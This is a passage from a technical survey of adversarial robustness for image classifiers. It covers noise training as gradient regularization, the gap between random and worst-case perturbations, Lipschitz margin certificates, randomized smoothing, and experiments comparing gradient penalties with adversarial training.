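$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)+b-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x+b-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

for noise of any size. This is ridge regression, the standard method of fitting a linear model with a penalty on the squared length of its weight vector. With weights $(3,-4)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.25.

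Rifai and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two methods also have similar effects on small neural networks. On MNIST, noise reduced the test error from 1.82% to 1.33%, and an explicit penalty on the output gradient reduced it to 1.31%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, both methods reduced the test error from 5.74% to 4.85%. These are errors on clean images, so they do not show that the two methods give the same robustness.

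### The cross-entropy version

For cross-entropy with two classes, let $s$ be the lead of the correct class, meaning its score minus the other class's score. The probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and the loss is $-\log p$. Its first derivative with respect to $s$ is $-(1-p)$ and its second is $p(1-p)$, so the same expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x+\xi)] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s\|_2^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,(1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_s$$

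where $H_s$ holds the second derivatives of the lead. The curvature term averages out, by Bishop's argument, when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels. Bishop writes the gradient term as $\|\nabla p\|_2^2/(p(1-p))$, which is the same quantity, because $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla s$.

For logistic regression, where the lead is linear in the input, the curvature term is zero. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that the remaining penalty, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, does not depend on the label, since $p(1-p)$ has the same value whichever class is correct. A model can reduce this penalty by shrinking its weights or making more confident predictions.

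Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the gradient term for any number of classes, as part of a study of noise in every layer. For noise in the input alone, it equals

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\|\nabla f_k - \bar g\|_2^2, \qquad \bar g = \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k$$

This is the variance of the class gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. A change to the image that moves all the scores by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty, because the prediction stays the same. The curvature term becomes $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_{f_k}$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) derive both terms in *Shortcut Invariance* for noise whose strength differs between coordinates, and note that the curvature term is zero wherever the scores are locally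 linear.

### Output gradients and loss gradients

Noise training and double backpropagation both add a squared gradient to the loss, but noise training penalises the gradient of the output, while double backpropagation penalises the gradient of the loss.

For squared error, the chain rule gives $\nabla_x L = 2(f-y)\nabla f$. The double-backpropagation penalty is therefore proportional to

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = 4\,(f-y)^2\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2$$

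It vanishes once the network fits the example perfectly, however steep the output is there. The noise penalty $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$ stays at full strength.

The two penalties differ less for cross-entropy, because both shrink as the network grows confident. With two classes, $\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\nabla s$, so the squared loss gradient has a factor of $(1-p)^2$, while the noise penalty has a factor of $p(1-p)$. The table compares these factors without the constants $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2/2$, which set the strength of each penalty.

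| Probability of the correct class | Double backpropagation, $(1-p)^2$ | Noise training, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

At 99.9% confidence, the noise penalty is about a thousandth of the squared slope, while the double-backpropagation penalty is a millionth. Much of this gap comes from squaring the loss gradient. The unsquared loss-gradient penalty that matches one-step adversarial training is $(1-p)\|\nabla s\|$, which shrinks at nearly the same rate as the noise penalty as confidence rises.

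A penalty on the derivatives of the scores themselves does not fade. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) proposes penalizing the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs. For a linear model, this is again a penalty on the squared weights. But Etmann notes that computing the full penalty multiplies the computation needed for double backpropagation by the number of classes. A suitable algorithm can reduce that by up to a third for ReLU-like networks.

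### Large noise and piecewise-linear networks

The derivation relies on a Taylor expansion, and the terms it drops grow quickly with the noise level. In the $x^2$ example with a target of 1, the exact increase in loss is $4\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$. The second term is less than 1% of the first at $\sigma = 0.1$ but three quarters of it at $\sigma = 1$.

Wager and colleagues found that for logistic regression the second-order formula is usually accurate but underestimates the true noise penalty when the model is very confident. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 and the noise shifts the lead with a standard deviation of 3. The formula predicts that the average loss will rise by 0.030, but it rises by 0.116. The noise eliminates the lead in about one copy in twenty, and these copies account for most of the increase. Large noise can therefore reveal a nearby error even when the slope of the loss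 at the image is very small.

ReLU networks cause a different problem. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kinks where units switch on or off. The formula is accurate as long as the noise rarely crosses a kink. Suppose a single ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0,x)$, has an input of $-0.05$, a target of 0 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The unit is off, so its slope and curvature are zero and the formula predicts no penalty. But about 31% of the noisy inputs are positive, and the average loss is 0.0021. If the unit had been firmly on and its output without noise had matched the target, the average loss would have been 0.01. The loss under noise therefore reflects kinks within reach of the noise, which a gradient penalty computed only at the image misses.

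An explicit gradient penalty on a ReLU network jumps whenever a change in the weights or the input switches a unit on or off, although Etmann argues that training on batches of examples makes these jumps fairly harmless. The loss under noise does not jump, because the network's output is continuous.

For squared error there is an exact formula that needs no Taylor expansion. Let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\xi)]$ be the average output over the noise. Then

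$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (\bar f(x)-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(x+\xi)]$$

for any network and any amount of noise. Training fits the averaged function to the target and penalises how much the output varies around that average. (The same kind of averaging underlies randomized smoothing, a method of obtaining guarantees.) With large noise, however, the network's output on the clean image can differ from the average that training fitted.

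Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analyse training with noise that is not small in a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. As the number of noisy copies of each input grows, noise training becomes equivalent to ordinary training with a weighted ridge penalty on the second layer and a different activation function. The result depends on a conjecture about the distribution of the network's outputs, which they checked by simulation but did not prove.

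Camuto and colleagues measured how much of the effect of noise their gradient term leaves out. They added noise at every layer of six-layer networks, with variances from 0.1 to 4, and found that the gradient term was larger than the rest of the effect combined, both before training and during the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the gradient term instead of noise had test losses similar to those of networks trained with noise. The theory assumes infinitely differentiable functions, so it does not strictly cover ReLU networks.

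### Random and worst-case changes to a linear score

Noise training perturbs inputs at random, and in high dimensions random perturbations are much weaker than an attacker's. For example, a linear score might give each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values a weight of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so that the weight vector has $\ell_2$ length 1. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 then shifts the score by $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, as with the single neuron considered earlier.

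Now change every value by the same 8/255 but choose each sign by a coin toss. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

$$\frac{8}{255}\,\|w\|_2 = \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.03$$

The attack is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as effective, although both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount. The small contributions all add up in the attack, whereas they mostly cancel when the signs are random. A random perturbation would have to be nearly 28 standard deviations from the mean to have half the effect of the attack.

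*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this square-root gap for linear classifiers and perturbations measured in $\ell_2$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends it to other norms. Under $\ell_\infty$, the gap is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, up to constants that depend on the chosen error rate. This ratio is $\sqrt d$ for equal weights and about $0.8\sqrt d$ for a randomly chosen weight vector, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the score depends on a single pixel value, the ratio is 1, because an attacker can only push that value up or down, which the noise also does.

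Noise training therefore needs large noise to shift a linear score as much as an attack does. An $\ell_2$ attack of length $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and Gaussian noise shifts it with a standard deviation of $\sigma\|w\|_2$. For typical noise to match an attack with the usual budget of 0.5, $\sigma$ must be 0.5, which is half the brightness range on every pixel value and gives the noise a total length of about 28.

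### The half-space model

The same geometry makes it possible to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues model the error set around an image as a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let the boundary be at distance $r$ from the clean image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noisy image is an error when this number exceeds $r$, so the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

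$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a given error rate and $\sigma$, this distance does not depend on the dimension, but the typical length of the noise does. In three dimensions, a typical noise sample has length $0.1\sqrt3 \approx 0.17$, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance. So a classifier can be 99% accurate under noise of length 5.54 and still fail on a perturbation of length 0.23 chosen to cause an error.

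By the same formula, a classifier with its boundary at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 could make errors on only $\Phi(-5)$ of the noisy images at $\sigma = 0.1$, or about one in 3.5 million. An ordinary test with a few thousand noise samples per image is too small to distinguish this classifier from one whose nearest error is much closer.

Trained networks do not have flat boundaries, although Ford and colleagues' measurements came out close to the half-space prediction.

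### How flat the boundary must be

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, work out how curved the boundary between two classes can be while the square-root gap still holds. For each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They measure curvature by the smallest radius $R$ among these balls, which is infinite for a flat boundary.

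A rough calculation shows why $R$ has to be large. A random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so noise has to move the input about $\sqrt d\, r$, nearly all of it sideways, to reach a boundary at distance $r$. Over that sideways distance, a boundary with radius of curvature $R$ bends by about $d r^2/(2R)$. The flat approximation holds only if this is much less than $r$, which requires $R$ to be much larger than $d r/2$. The theorem is stricter and requires $R$ to be at least $5 d r$ times a constant greater than 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error.

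Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation, but only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. When the decision boundary's curvature is low enough, the attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the unrestricted worst case. Random noise is the case $m = 1$, where the factor is about $\sqrt d$. If the subspace has 1% of the input's dimensions, the factor is only about ten, which is far less than for random noise when $d$ is large. In a large photograph, a perturbation of that size may still be hard to see.

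They tested this on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With $m$ at 1% of the dimension, the required perturbations were on average 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted length. The agreement is close, but the curvature condition relaxes in proportion to $m$, so these tests are less demanding than tests with pure noise would be. On CIFAR-10, $m$ was about 31, and the condition for a single random direction is at least 31 times as strict.

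### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the error set. Suppose a fraction $\mu < \tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image are errors. Then, as Ford and colleagues put it, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the error set is a half-space. The more general form says that the share of noisy copies with an error within distance $\epsilon$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma)$. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23 of them, and at least 99.6% have one within 0.5. No training method can avoid this without reducing the error rate in noise.

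The bound looks the same as the half-space formula, but it measures distance from the noisy copies rather than from the clean image. These distances can be very different. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length very close to 5.54, and about 1% of samples are longer than 5.7. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, as the bound requires, while the clean image is 5.7 from one. The error rate in noise therefore puts no useful upper limit on the clean image's robustness without a further assumption about the boundary, such as that it is nearly flat.

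## Theory of guarantees: what a bound on the slope proves

Neither a small gradient at one point nor a low average error rate under noise rules out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one misclassified input within the allowed distance. A proof of robustness requires a bound on the slope that holds everywhere within that distance. The predicted class must also lead the others by more than an attacker could erase at that slope over that distance.

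### The margin certificate

Let $F$ be the function that turns an image into a vector of class scores, with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ under the $\ell_2$ norm. Let the margin $M(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival. Then no perturbation with $\ell_2$ length below

$$R(x) = \frac{M(x)}{L\sqrt2}$$

can change the predicted label. Brau and colleagues build their whole tutorial around this result.

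The $\sqrt2$ comes from the smallest change to the score vector that closes the margin, which lowers the winning score by $M/2$ and raises the rival's by $M/2$. This change has length $M/\sqrt2$. A perturbation of length $r$ moves the vector by at most $Lr$, so it can close the margin only if $r$ is at least $M/(L\sqrt2)$.

Suppose $L = 1$ and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4. The margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is $0.7/\sqrt2 \approx 0.495$, just short of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. A margin of 0.71 would be enough. If the $\ell_\infty$ norm measures both images and scores, every score can move by the full $L\epsilon$ at once, so the divisor rises from $\sqrt2$ to 2.

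Once $L$ is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass. A certificate can hold for a wrong label as well as a right one, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius.

### Why a small slope is not enough

The certified radius, like the first-order estimate of the distance to an error, is a ratio of margin to slope, so training that shrinks both in the same proportion does not make any image more robust.

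Finlay and Oberman illustrate this with the softmax temperature $T$, the number by which the network divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, which shrinks the gradients but also the gap between the correct class and its rival. A low temperature moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which widens the gap but makes the probabilities change abruptly at the decision boundary.

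In a two-class example, the correct class is ahead by 4, and its lead falls by 2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The boundary is therefore 2 units away at any temperature. The table shows what a certificate based on the probabilities can guarantee.

| Temperature | Gap between the probabilities | Steepest slope of the gap | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 10 | 0.10 |
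| 1 | 0.964 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.1 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

At high temperatures, the gap and the slope shrink at the same rate, so the guarantee approaches the value that the raw scores would give, not zero as Finlay and Oberman write. They are right that it approaches zero at low temperatures. At $T = 0.1$, the slope at the image itself is about $10^{-16}$, which could stall a gradient-based attack even though the boundary has not moved.

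### A local bound with a first-order error

A global Lipschitz constant is set by the steepest point in input space, which may be far from any real image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first such guarantee that depends only on slopes near the image. For each rival class, they divide the predicted class's lead over it by the maximum slope of that lead within distance $r$ of the image. The smallest quotient is a safe radius, capped at $r$ because the calculation doesn't check slopes beyond $r$.

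Finding the steepest gradient in a whole neighbourhood is hard. Finlay and Oberman instead use the gradient at the image and add a term for the error of the straight-line approximation. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the most by which the loss can exceed its first-order prediction, over all images and all perturbations up to size $\epsilon$. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_* + \omega(\epsilon)$$

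where $L(x)$ is again the loss, and the image is safe at budget $\epsilon$ if

$$\frac{\ell_0 - L(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla_x L\|_*} \ge \epsilon$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the loss below which the network always classifies correctly. Suppose the gap $\ell_0 - L(x)$ is 1, the gradient norm is 5 and the budget is 0.1. The first-order rise in loss is then $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, or half the gap. If the error term is 0.2, the input passes the test, since $(1 - 0.2)/5 = 0.16$ exceeds the budget. If the error term is 0.6, it fails, since $(1 - 0.6)/5 = 0.08$ is below the budget.

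In practice, the error term can determine whether a certificate is possible. For their bounds, Finlay and Oberman define the loss as the rival class's probability minus the correct class's, so the gap is at most 1. They estimated $\omega(0.5)$ at 1.80 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so no image can be certified at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For a network trained with a strong gradient penalty, the estimate was 0.02.

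But these are only estimates, because nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman sampled perturbed images and extrapolated to the maximum, so the bound is a heuristic and sometimes fails. For one network trained with a gradient penalty, the upper bound on the error rate was 55.3% under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, yet attacks caused errors on 58.7% of the images.

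### Penalties and built-in limits

A gradient penalty alone does not guarantee robustness, because it measures the slope only at a finite set of training images, and the function can be arbitrarily steep between them. Hein and Andriushchenko also proposed a penalty on the differences between the class gradients, but their guarantee comes from checking the slope around each image after training.

Lipschitz-bounded networks have the limit built into their architecture. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so $L = 1$ holds for every image. ReLUs meet this condition. A weight matrix meets it if its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most 1.

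Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value is enough for the guarantee, but it can shrink the other directions too much. A direction that every layer halves is a thousand times weaker after ten layers. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to get them:

- A penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ pulls each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality. It leaves small errors that multiply. If every layer can stretch a vector by 5%, twenty layers can stretch it by a factor of 2.65.
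- A formula such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ gives an orthogonal matrix for any square matrix of free parameters $\theta$, so ordinary training can adjust $\theta$ without restriction.
- An optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enforces the constraint in the optimiser. Each update multiplies the current matrix by a rotation close to the identity. A few terms of a power series approximate this rotation well, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error. Convolutions, the standard way to combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and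 possibly flip its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

A limit on the slope guarantees little if the margins are tiny, so these networks also need a loss that rewards large margins. One choice is $\max(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\epsilon - M)$, which is zero once the network certifies the correct label at radius $\epsilon$. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

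The proof also assumes that the software computes $L$ correctly. A common algorithm for the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping the algorithm early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and coworkers found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance.

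### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, bound the slope without constraining the network. They turn any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often.

Suppose the base classifier gives label A to a noisy copy of an image with probability $p$. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ also shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\delta$. The proof calculates how far $p$ could fall for the worst possible base classifier.

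That classifier would assign A to a region that holds a share $p$ of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one. The region therefore consists of the points with the highest ratio of likelihood under the original cloud to likelihood under the shifted one. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, this ratio depends only on the position along $\delta$, so the worst region is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

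To hold a share $p$ of the original cloud, the half-space must have its boundary at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the probability of A is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Label A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius

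$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the same formula as in the half-space model, but here it is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier and holds for any base classifier. The base classifier itself may still misclassify an input right next to the image.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a label at image $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. Applying this to both the leading label A and the runner-up B gives

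$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

This version can certify an image even when no label has a majority. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.147.

The probabilities must be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and takes a lot of computation. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) use 10,000 noisy copies per image in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* and accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that $p \ge 0.9993$, so the one-label formula gives a radius of at most about $3.2\sigma$.

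More noise raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii. Their system uses one smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image and another to classify it. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance within which the chosen noise level stays the same and the distance within which the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was higher than that of earlier variable-noise methods by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. The system uses about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

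### Why the base classifier needs noise training

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius depends on how consistently that classifier labels noisy images. An ordinary network does this badly, and noise training prepares it for the task. (The alternative is to put a denoising model in front of the classifier.)

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares base classifiers trained with and without noise, for perturbations measured in $\ell_1$. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, two earlier methods that smooth with Laplace noise certified 10.6% and 12.8% of images when the base classifiers were trained without noise, little better than guessing among ten classes. With noise training, the same methods certified 55.7% and 60.4%.

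A gradient penalty can do part of what training with noise does. Finlay and Oberman expected this from Bishop's result, and they applied Cohen and colleagues' procedure to a CIFAR-10 network trained with a squared $\ell_2$ gradient penalty. They compared it with Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network and with one from Salman and colleagues (2019), who attack the smoothed classifier during training. The table shows certified accuracy at four $\ell_2$ radii, converted from Finlay and Oberman's certified error rates.

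| Training of the base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient penalty | 53% | 37% | 20% | 10% |
| Noise | 60% | 43% | 32% | 23% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 74% | 57% | 48% | 38% |

The penalised network comes fairly close to the noise-trained one at small radii but drops to chance at a radius of 1.0. This fits the theory, since a penalty on the gradient at the image matches noise training only when the noise is small, and large radii need large noise.

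These figures are from 2019, and much higher ones have appeared since. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% with Laplace noise and 86.1% with uniform noise at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5. At radius 3.0, its certified accuracy with Laplace noise is 76.1%, compared with about 7% for the earlier Laplace methods. But the method replaces sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each image and approximates the distribution of its outputs. Without a bound on the error of those approximations, such figures are estimates of robustness rather than proven guarantees.

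### How loose the bounds are

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid bound on the slope of any ordinary feed-forward or convolutional network, but the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Delattre and colleagues compared this product with the steepest slope a gradient-based search found near the test images.

| Network | Noise in training ($\sigma$) | Slope found by search | Product of layer constants |
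|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | $2.34 \times 10^{10}$ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | $9.71 \times 10^{9}$ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

For the ordinary ResNet-110, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Noise training cut the network's slope near the images by a factor of about twelve, but the layer product fell by only slightly more than half. At two intermediate noise levels, the product was over a trillion. The layer product therefore doesn't reflect most of the smoothness that noise training creates. For LiResNet, which was designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the two columns nearly agree.

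The search cannot supply a certificate either, because it may have missed a steeper place. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes proven upper bounds on the slope within a small ball around an image. Working layer by layer, the method bounds the values that each neuron can receive from inputs in the ball, then uses those bounds to limit the slope of the neuron's activation function. For example, a ReLU that stays off throughout the ball has zero slope there.

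Smaller balls allow much tighter bounds. For a random 30-layer network with a layer product of $3.07 \times 10^{10}$, the best version of the method gave a bound of about 940,000 for a ball of radius 1. At radius 1/3,125 it gave 0.0015, which matched the slope at the centre to four significant figures.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested whether networks with lower certified slopes resist attacks better. They trained two small MNIST networks of the same design, one normally and one with a penalty on the Jacobian, and both reached at least 98% clean accuracy. For a ball of radius 0.5, the certified slope was 78.7 for the ordinary network and 60.0 for the penalised one. PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 caused errors on 9.65% of test images for the ordinary network and 4.25% for the penalised one.

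The penalised network had lower slopes and fewer errors at all eight radii tested, but the comparison covers only two networks, with slopes computed at only 20 images. The size of the difference in slope was also a poor predictor of the difference in errors. At radius 1/256, the certified slopes were 14.6 to 21.1 for the ordinary network and 5.5 to 9.7 for the penalised one, a much larger relative gap than at radius 0.5. Yet the error rates were 1.95% and 1.87%, probably because perturbations this small add very few errors to those on clean images.

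The certified radii are still far smaller than those at which attacks usually fail. For the penalised network, the average certified radius over the 20 images was 0.012, about six times the radius from the layer product. PGD failed to fool the same network on more than 95% of test images at a radius of 0.5. The method can't certify a radius larger than that of the ball over which it bounds the slope, but a larger ball gives a looser bound. For one image, the certified radius rose from 0.0115 to 0.0156 as the ball's radius shrank from 0.5 to 1/64, then fell to 0.0078 at 1/128.

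### Are Lipschitz-bounded networks too restrictive?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) objected in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that networks with a small layer product cannot represent some very simple functions. The absolute value $|x|$ never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second, which adds two numbers, has a constant of 2, so the layer product is twice the function's true constant.

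Huster and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of ReLU layers does better. Along any straight line through input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most $2k$, where $k$ is the network's layer product. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes add another 2, so $k$ must be at least 2. The slope of a function such as $\sin x$ never stops changing, so no network with finite $k$ can approximate it closely along the whole line.

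They objected to how researchers bounded the slope but defended Lipschitz constants in principle. If images from different classes are always more than $c$ apart, some function with Lipschitz constant $2/c$ classifies every image correctly under any perturbation smaller than $c/2$. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in $\ell_\infty$, which would allow a radius of 0.196, about six times the usual perturbation limit. But the function in their proof relies on the distance to the nearest known image, and they expected it to do poorly on new images.

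Later designs removed the obstacle. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) replaced ReLUs with units that sort small groups of values. Sorting the pair $(x, -x)$ and keeping the larger value gives $|x|$ with a layer product of 1. Brau and colleagues report that such networks can approximate any single-output Lipschitz function, although the proof uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and does not directly extend to $\ell_2$.

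ReLUs can also work if the network has shortcut connections. One kind of 1-Lipschitz residual layer computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

With a single input and $W = -1$, this is $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. According to Brau and colleagues, the question is still open for functions with several outputs, which include most classifiers.

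Huster and colleagues also found that adding layers barely improved the certificates. Hu and colleagues describe the same problem in later work, where most networks had at most 32 million parameters and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt, which uses an activation based on the absolute value, kept improving as it grew to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

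## Experiments comparing gradient penalties with adversarial training on small images

The first-order argument implies that a gradient penalty should protect a network about as well as adversarial training against small perturbations, and that adversarial training should protect it better against larger ones. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups compared the two methods on small images. They used very different perturbation sizes, and some compared the penalty with a weak form of adversarial training, which may explain why their conclusions seem to conflict.

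### One-step attacks and transferred examples

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, greyscale SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They compared ordinary training, double backpropagation, one-step adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, and defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy. For double backpropagation, they chose the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy against one-step attacks built on other networks while keeping at least 97% of the network's normal accuracy on clean validation images.

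They then built adversarial images against each network and tested every network on all the images. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the network under attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network and applies it to the target.

The penalised networks were the most accurate against transferred one-step attacks with large budgets, though adversarial training sometimes did slightly better at budgets up to 0.3. Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that their penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Perturbations computed on a penalised network also fooled all the other networks about equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best accuracy against white-box attacks and most transfer attacks, but no network withstood perturbations transferred from a penalised one. An attacker can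 train a penalised network too, which limits the value of the defence.

All these accuracy figures come from one-step attacks, and the adversarial training also used one step. Mądry and colleagues published their multi-step version in the same year, and their CIFAR-10 network was ten percentage points less accurate against a twenty-step attack than against a one-step attack. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the penalty compares with strong adversarial training.

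### Errors that look reasonable to people

Ross and Doshi-Velez also claimed that penalised networks make errors that people find easier to understand. They altered digits until each network predicted a chosen wrong digit, the target. On MNIST they used JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential pixels one or two at a time, and on SVHN they used repeated gradient-sign steps. For the penalised network, some of the altered digits looked like the target. If an attacker has to turn a 0 into something like a 6 before the network predicts 6, that prediction should not count as an error.

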